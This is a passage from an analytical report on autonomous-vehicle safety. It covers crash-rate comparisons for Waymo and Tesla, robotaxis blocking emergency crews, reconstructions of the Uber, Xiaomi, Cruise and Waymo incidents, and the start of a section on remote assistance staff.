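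Insurance claims provide a separate check, because people file them for their own reasons. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Because Waymo took part in the study, this evidence isn't fully independent.

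All of these rates describe Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage. Jang's analysis can cover every company because it compares only the types of crashes, not how often they happen. A smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes involve a single vehicle or a car turning across oncoming traffic. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts, and its crash types matched the structured data only 74% of the time. The finding on single-vehicle crashes holds up after correcting for those errors, but the finding on turns is less certain.

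### Tesla's three kinds of trip

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. It later added driverless trips, and it also tests vehicles with a driver at the wheel. News stories often combine the crashes from all three kinds of operation into one total.

The early figures come mainly from trips with an employee on board as a monitor. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek divided roughly 800,000 paid miles by that number and got one crash every 57,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) described as nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash. But the 14 include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few people would report. Electrek's figure is therefore a poor guide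 to how the cars compare with human drivers, though it shows that they were having low-speed mishaps with a monitor on board.

By autumn 2026, the total had reached 43 crashes, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). AutoGuide reports that the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph and that none happened on a highway. Its staff wrote the article using AI and then edited it, so these numbers need to be checked against NHTSA's file, although the total is consistent with the earlier counts of 14 and 22.

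AutoGuide describes the file as one for driverless operation, but not all 43 crashes were driverless. In one of its examples, a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a flooded pothole with a safety monitor on board. The low median speed also has several possible explanations, since a car's speed is zero whether another driver hits it at a red light or it has stopped somewhere it shouldn't. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said in July that in the incidents so far, others had hit stationary Teslas. AutoGuide lists a pickup truck that hit a stationary Cybercab in September, but also a Cybercab that carried a passenger over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and off a curb.

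Tesla claims no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026. If the claim is right, it is mildly encouraging. Over that distance, we would expect about ten injury crashes at the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, and one or two at Waymo's own rate there. A car that crashes as often as an average human driver would therefore be unlikely to have none, but the result doesn't show whether Tesla's cars are better or worse than Waymo's. It also shows almost nothing about serious injuries, because human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.5 such crashes over the same distance.

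The mileage also grew fast. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), so nearly nine-tenths of the 3.11 million miles date from about the last three months. A quickly growing fleet could explain that, but so could a change in what Tesla counts, and "notable" is a looser standard than "no injuries". Outsiders can't settle the question from the crash reports because Tesla withholds the written accounts as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026).

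Crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers appear in a separate federal file for Level 2 systems. The file lists four from September 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. One of the four happened at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway.

### Why the groups can't be compared directly

It would be easy to read these records as showing that Cybercabs are safer without a driver, because both reported injuries happened with one on board. The fleets differ in too many other ways:

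| Fleet | Person on board | Where it drove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2019 | Safety driver | Phoenix streets up to 45 mph | 27 contacts prevented in 6.1 million miles |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | No employee | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles |
| Tesla robotaxi | Safety monitor | Mostly low-speed streets and parking lots | Crashes mixed with driverless ones |
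| Tesla robotaxi | No employee | Mostly low-speed streets and parking lots | Company claims no injuries in 3.11 million miles |
| Tesla Cybercab tests | Test driver | Several states, including highways | Two minor-injury crashes in September 2026 |

Companies remove the safety driver where their software already works well and keep one where the software is new or the roads are harder. That choice alone would make driverless cars look safer, even if safety drivers prevented many crashes. The software and the reporting rules also change over time. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about nearly any physical contact. Since then, they have had to report minor damage only if it exceeds a threshold, so most of Waymo's earlier record was collected under stricter reporting rules than Tesla's.

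The federal categories can mislead as well. Jang found that Waymo records its driverless crashes as having no operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes with no operator therefore gets almost entirely Waymo crashes. Driverless cars are also much more often empty, which lowers the number of injuries for reasons unrelated to driving. In Jang's data, 52% had nobody inside when they crashed, compared with 3% of supervised cars.

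The cleanest test would run the same software on the same streets, with safety drivers assigned to cars at random. If safety drivers cut injury crashes by 25%, detecting the difference reliably at Waymo's current injury-crash rate would take roughly 330 million miles in each group. Simulating the disengagements, as Schwall and colleagues did, needs far less driving. Updating that work with current software and outside reviewers would answer the question better than another comparison of crash totals.

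### Hit from behind

A cautious car brakes early and stops often, so other drivers are likely to hit it from behind. The California State Assembly cites a study of crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 in which 58% were rear-end collisions. That figure includes any crashes in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead, though these are probably few. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

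Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. But Waymo's cars still have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers would. The share is high mainly because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes of other kinds.

It is more useful to compare how often, per mile, people rear-end automated cars and each other. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

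Waymo's larger dataset suggests a smaller benefit. An ordinary rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car, so a fleet that never hit others but was hit as often as human-driven cars would have 50% fewer rear-end crashes. Waymo had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. This suggests that others run into Waymo's cars and cause an injury about as often per mile as they do with human-driven cars, though the inference is rough because some crashes involve several vehicles.

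The records don't show that caution has made rear-end crashes more frequent than among human drivers, but they don't rule out that it causes some. In five of the rear-end contacts in the 2020 report, a following driver didn't respond in time as a Waymo slowed during a turn. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints of inappropriate hard braking and rear-end crashes, and closed the case in August 2024 once the company had recalled its software.

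Jang argues that unusual braking isn't distorting the figures, because automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it. A better test would compare how hard the cars braked in the seconds before each crash. California now requires test fleets to report hard braking on faster roads.

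### Blocked lanes and emergency crews

A stopped car can also do harm without being hit. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned robotaxi stops that had blocked lanes for several minutes to hours. It learned of them largely from emergency calls and believed that most went unreported, because they happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stopped car. Later that year, activists deliberately caused some stops by placing traffic cones on robotaxis' hoods.

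San Francisco's emergency responders counted at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), nobody could definitively show that any of these cases had harmed a person, but they did delay crews and distract them during emergencies.

The most serious case so far occurred in Austin at about 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026. After a shooting outside a bar killed three people and injured more than a dozen, a Waymo standing across the road blocked emergency vehicles on their way to the scene. A police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). It is unclear whether the delay made anyone's injuries worse. A human driver might also have frozen there, but emergency crews could have shouted at the driver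 to move.

Tandon and colleagues classify 11 publicly reported incidents as apparent failures of perception (recognizing what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). They assign the Austin case to perception and planning, because the car would have needed to recognize the emergency and then clear a path. They assign San Francisco's repeated lane blockages to planning and control. Control appears in seven incidents, planning in six and perception in five, with seven incidents counted in two categories.

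The classification is useful as a list of problems that a better stopping rule wouldn't fix. For example, a car that fails to interpret a police officer's gesture will stay in the way however well it parks. But the counts are weak evidence of which failures are most common, because five of the 11 incidents come from coverage of one hearing, one involves a food-delivery robot, and several aren't stops at all, such as a car that drove through an emergency scene into downed wires. Tandon and colleagues also didn't have the vehicles' logs. Without them, a car that never detected an ambulance looks the same as one that detected it but couldn't find a way out.

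### What crash rates leave out

None of this appears in a crash rate unless there is a collision. Waymo says that its comparison accounts for the danger of cars that stop unexpectedly, because it includes any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. It leaves out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo, even if the car may have contributed. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. This exclusion is fair in that it keeps the two crash rates comparable, since police data don't count untouched human-driven vehicles either. But it also leaves out harm to the people whom a badly placed stop is most likely to hurt.

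Federal crash data indirectly show how often automated cars couldn't continue after a crash. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. Automated cars are usually the ones that get hit, often at low speed, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume automated driving even if it is barely damaged. A minor collision can therefore end the passenger's trip and block the lane until the tow truck arrives.

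Measuring the rate of harmful stops properly would require a definition that doesn't depend on who complains. One could use vehicle logs to count every stop in an active lane that lasts longer than a set time without a traffic reason, and record how long each stop lasted and whom it blocked. California's new immobilization reports will provide some of this data, but they won't cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance and then drives off by itself.

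Blocked lanes in general can reasonably be counted per mile, because a car can stop in the wrong place anywhere it drives, but blocked emergency crews are better counted per encounter with an emergency vehicle. Suppose two fleets each drive 10 million miles and block ten crews. One works downtown, meets 1,000 emergency vehicles and blocks 1% of them. The other works in quiet suburbs, meets 100 and blocks 10%, so it will cause far more trouble when it expands. The vehicles' cameras and microphones could count these encounters. Counting them for human drivers would be harder, perhaps requiring cameras on ambulances and fire engines, but without that count nobody can say whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers.

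The time also needs a weight. Two minutes in front of an ambulance may matter more than an hour on an empty side street, so a useful total would be

harm from stops = encounters × probability of blocking × minutes blocked × harm per minute

with a separate line for each kind of road user. The last term is the hardest, because it depends on the patient.

Waymo estimates that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. To cancel that benefit, the cars' stops would have to cause about one additional death or serious injury for every 5 million miles. The publicly known cases fall far below that rate. But they may miss some of the harm, because it is much harder to tell whether a patient would have recovered with two more minutes than to count the fire engines that a robotaxi held up.

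## Five incidents and what investigators found

Crash rates can show that a fallback works badly, but they rarely show why. Reconstructions of single incidents sometimes show why. Outsiders investigated two of the five incidents in detail, those in which vehicles from Uber's and Cruise's test fleets killed or injured people. The accounts of the other three rely more on what Xiaomi and Waymo chose to disclose.

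### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's test software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

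The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and traveling at 44 mph. The software then changed its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
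| 1.5 | Other, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Deliberate delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends, alarm sounds, car starts to slow |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. Because it repeatedly reclassified Herzberg, it kept treating her as stationary, although she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

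The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly. It was about 50 m away when the software first labeled her a bicycle, and it needed about 28 m to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s².

Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because the system raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. If full braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake fully. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the delay began, and the brakes had worked instantly, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead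 of 39.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the safety driver, who had spent about a third of the trip looking down toward her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The vigilance research predicts this kind of lapse, but Uber had made it more likely. It had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn, and managers rarely looked at the recordings from the camera that filmed the driver.

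The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. A court later sentenced the driver to probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. I find that outcome hard to reconcile with Uber's engineering decisions, because the company weakened the automatic fallback on the grounds that a person was there to catch emergencies, then did little to make sure the person was watching.

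Uber stopped testing for nine months. When it resumed, it put two employees in each car, monitored them in real time, removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

### Xiaomi in Anhui, March 2025

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways. Despite its name, this is Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver was the fallback and had to watch the road the whole time.

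Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Feature active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right and presses the brake to 38% |
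| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |

Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. The driver responded about a second after the warning, well under the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' collection of takeover experiments. The quick reaction did not save anyone, because the warning came only two to four seconds before the impact.

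Whether the driver could still have avoided the crash depends on those two seconds of uncertainty. At 116 km/h a car covers 32 m every second and needs about 65 m to stop under firm braking of 8 m/s². With two seconds' warning, the barrier was about 64 m away, and even a driver who braked fully as the alarm sounded would have hit it. With four seconds, it was nearly 130 m away, and a driver who braked firmly after one second could have stopped in 97 m. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h, at which the car still had 70% of the kinetic energy it had before it slowed.

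The car's automatic emergency braking was unlikely to help because, as Xiaomi acknowledged, it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. So the driver had to notice the closure before the car detected it, after at least 17 minutes in which the car had apparently done the driving without trouble.

Xiaomi's timeline does not establish how visible the roadworks were, where the driver was looking in the last few seconds, what started the fire or whether the occupants could have opened the doors. When Xiaomi published the data, it said it had not yet been able to examine the car. The company also had a great deal to lose, although the sequence it published does not make it look good.

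That April, Chinese regulators told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as self-driving. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update because the highway feature might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle some extreme situations. The recall concerns the same kind of failure as the crash, but it does not prove that this defect caused the crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

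On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

In January 2024, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, published a review they had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The robotaxi had been traveling at about 19 mph. It began to brake just before it hit the pedestrian, but had hardly slowed by then.

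The first stop was the right response, and the car should have stayed there. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to different types of collision, so that a car could clear the lane after a minor one. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and reached between 7 and 8 mph.

A camera on the left of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning at an abnormal speed, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have driven further, since the maneuver allowed up to 100 feet.

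Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. That seems right. A driver who has hit something and can't see it will usually get out and look, and cameras cannot easily replace that check.

The case shows a problem with ranking stopping places in advance, since most such rankings put the side of the road above a live traffic lane. Every minimal risk maneuver involves some movement, and after a collision a car should move only if it has positively established that nobody is beneath or against it. Failing to detect a person is not enough to establish that. Waiting in the lane for a remote worker to check the cameras would have delayed the traffic behind by a few minutes.

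Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay still after more kinds of collision. By then it had lost its driverless permits. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted after claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging in words. It blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and found no deliberate plan to deceive.

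The crash also followed a series of incidents in August 2023. Days after a state commission let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours, its cars froze at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could only suspend or revoke permits at the time, so it and Cruise agreed that the company would voluntarily halve its fleet. Those incidents gave Cruise a strong reason to want its cars out of the way after a minor collision. There is no evidence that this pressure shaped the pull-over rule, but a developer that responds to complaints about blocked lanes by making its cars move sooner should expect the same problem.

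General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, and Cruise's driverless service never returned.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights along major streets. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars had three layers of response. They treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and could pull over. The first layer often worked, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots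 in waves.

These checks, a precaution left over from Waymo's early days, had worked in smaller outages. But when hundreds of cars need a check at once, the requests queue up, and cars wait much longer than they would if only one needed it.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* about what had gone wrong. The blackout might have cut the wireless links to the cars, or the remote workers might have had working links but been unable to suggest anything the cars' software would accept. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's account supports the idea of some kind of overload. It doesn't reveal whether the company had too few people or handled the queue badly, and it doesn't rule out that some cars' software rejected the advice it got.

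Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. When that happens, the order in which staff answer requests matters, because releasing the third car in a line does nothing until the first has moved. If the system handles every car as a separate case, a worker may spend time on a car that can't go anywhere.

He also applies his argument about automation levels to Waymo. He thinks Level 3 may be a better label than Level 4 for a car that waits for help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. Some cars appear to have done that on December 20. I don't think one afternoon of overload is enough to reclassify a whole fleet, but it does show that the pull-over layer did not start automatically when answers were late. Waymo says the cars pulled over because the company directed them to.

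Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is also of limited use because the company did not publish the number of requests, the longest wait or the number of cars that stalled. The California State Assembly writes that the cars completed their trips and returned to the depot, but one rider told The Drive that he had got out and walked, so this can't be true of every passenger's trip.

Waymo promised to revise its emergency plans with the city and update its training for first responders, in addition to the update that made its cars more decisive at dark signals. It had already trained more than 25,000 first responders.

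Whether a more decisive car is more dangerous depends on how many bad crossings the remote checks were preventing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car makes a dangerous mistake at one dark signal in 100,000 and that a remote check halves this rate. Over 7,000 crossings, the checks would prevent 0.035 mistakes, a small benefit compared with hours of blocked streets during an emergency. If the car made a dangerous mistake at one signal in 1,000, the checks would prevent 3.5 mistakes and be well worth some congestion. Waymo has presumably estimated the real number, but it hasn't published one.

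The update also tells cars only about power cuts, but a fleet can face other citywide disruptions. In July 2026, Waymo's cars disrupted traffic again during San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Waymo on freeways, April to July 2026

During the power cut, Waymo's cars recognized the situation but responded too hesitantly. On freeways in 2026, they drove into places they should have recognized as closed.

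Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It knew that roadworks might be a problem. At the launch, Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

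*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, describes what followed. On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

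Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that he and his fiancée were riding through a construction zone in May, with signs and lights around them and police behind, when the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighborhood.

In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. According to the filing, the software could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognize the construction zone, or both. The updated software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down if the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

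Waymo began installing the fix on June 16, and every driverless car had it by June 29. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which acknowledged the recall on June 17, still described the remedy as under development.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Press coverage came a month later, when Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* on July 29. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that Waymo started with limited or empty trips and admitted paying passengers later, though Waymo didn't say in the filing who was on board.

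### The November incidents and California's order

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

Two incidents in early November drew the most attention. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers describes the Waymo going briefly onto the shoulder. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down.

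On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, using a power it had gained in April to restrict a company's operations. It made the order public six days later. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Its spokesperson told KQED that the incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

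Waymo can apparently still test on California freeways with a person at the wheel. The order restricts the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and California issues a separate permit for testing with a driver. Waymo also told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. This is an inference, because neither statement expressly says that such testing may continue in California. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions possible tests with safety drivers only outside the state, and some outlets reported a ban on testing without distinguishing driverless tests from tests with a driver.

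The order does not affect Waymo's service on surface streets, where it makes most of its trips. To return to freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

Waymo went further than the order required and also stopped freeway trips in its other markets at the time, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 Waymo had no software remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

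The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. The recall covers cars that fail to stay stopped in such a case, so the car seems to have continued as if the instruction had lapsed. Like Uber's software, which lost a pedestrian's history each time it relabeled her, the car failed to retain information it already had. Waymo finished installing this fix on November 6, before it filed the recall.

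### Why more caution would not have been enough

The freeway incidents and the power cut call for nearly opposite remedies. At the dark signals, the cars had identified the problem but waited too long for confirmation. At the roadworks, where an overly cautious car would have slowed at the first cone, they drove on at speed because they had either not identified the problem or given it too low a priority.

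Nothing triggered the fallback. A car doesn't pull over or call a remote worker when its software classifies its lane as open. A risk-averse planner doesn't solve this, because it can't give extra weight to a danger that it hasn't predicted.

Waymo's description of the defect complicates this a little, because in some cases the software entered the closed lane while avoiding other freeway hazards. It was arguably being cautious about the wrong thing. For example, a truck might drift toward the car from the right while the lane on the left is closed behind a row of cones. If the software rates the truck as a much larger hazard than the cones, it will move left. Making it more cautious in general might only make it move left sooner. The software has to rank the hazards differently, which is the change the June update tried to make.

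That update also made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. This is a sensible way to deal with poor recognition, because the software doesn't have to identify the zone with certainty. But it still has to detect some sign of one, and a car that slows sharply on a freeway each time it passes a stray cone creates another danger.

A safety driver would probably have prevented most of these entries. Closure signs and cones are visible from a distance, and an attentive driver knows what they mean. The case for keeping a person on board is strongest when, as here, the software can't detect its own errors. Waymo has in effect conceded this by continuing its freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. But Uber's crash in Tempe happened with a safety driver on board, and Google's own volunteers stopped paying attention on freeways within weeks. The specialists will be useful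 as long as frequent closures or strict supervision keeps them alert.

Keeping the cars off freeways is the most cautious default, and it works, but it makes many passengers' trips longer and moves the cars onto streets with more pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody has published an estimate of whether this restriction makes the people in and around the cars safer.

### What single cases can show about rates

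We can't tell from these incidents how often such failures happen. If a fleet has had one fatal crash, the expected number over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. These five are also famous because they went wrong, and investigators don't write long reports about cars that stopped after a collision and stayed put.

Rising crash counts can also mislead. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

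The freeway entries look like a better basis for a rate because there are at least 24 of them. Waymo's first filing lists 13 over 38 days in spring, and the later documents list 11 over 40 days in autumn. These counts don't show how much the June update achieved, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had more cars and had added Austin to its freeway network. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal, or it may have risen if the cars were meeting fewer closures.

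The incidents are not independent either. Five happened on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area, three on November 5 and three on November 9. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake when they misread the same cones, so the 24 entries may represent fewer than ten separate failures. This makes any estimate less reliable and increases the danger to a road crew, who may face several cars in one night.

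Waymo says that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that the next entry would be harmless. Even if the 11 entries had been independent, the absence of injuries would be compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry.

A single case can refute a claim that something will not happen. One entry into a closed lane after the June update showed that the update hadn't solved the problem. A case can also reveal how a failure happens, as with the erased tracking history or the pull-over after a misread collision, and an engineer can fix the cause without knowing how common it is. So I think the DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt. It knew about the failure, people were working on foot in the cars' path, and one repair had already failed.

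Calculating a rate from the 11 autumn incidents would require knowing how many closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered between October 1 and November 9. If they encountered 1,000, they entered about 1% of them, but if they encountered 100,000, they entered only about one in 9,000. Waymo could probably work out the number from its logs and the states' roadworks records, and the DMV could ask for it before letting the cars back on the freeway.

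## Remote staff as the fallback

Waymo's remote staff were involved in both the San Francisco power cut and the company's first fix for its freeway problem. Other American developers also have remote staff, but companies differ in what they allow these staff to do. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they organize this work. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied in a letter dated February 17.

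### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car. In an example from Motional, a robotaxi developer, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area. It stops, sends information about the scene and proposes a plan. The remote worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the maneuver only if it detects no danger.

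Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed without help, as an extra check. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. The rest go to an available worker whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Workers answer within seconds on average, then return to a pool to wait for the next car.

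The car can reject a remote worker's advice. In one video that Waymo cites, a car delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into its path. May Mobility, another developer, lets its software reject, adjust or postpone a remote worker's suggestions.

Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars for signs of trouble. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that wears down a safety driver's attention, but they can help only when the software detects that it needs guidance.

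### Driving from a distance

A remote driver works from live video that the car sends. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive this way. Staff first try smaller commands, such as nudging the car a short distance, rebooting its systems or changing its route. If these fail, they can request direct control. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped, the system checks the connection and the car's condition, and the software limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a field employee to reach it.

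Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

This comes close to SAE International's definition of remote driving, which covers performing even part of the driving task in real time. In practice, it differs from Tesla's arrangement mostly in speed. At 2 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 20 m, so the worker has time to notice a mistake. On a freeway, though, the car spends those 22 seconds moving slowly in or beside fast traffic.

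### Slow links and lost links

Latency, the delay between the car and the remote worker, varies between companies. The figures below come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on these replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
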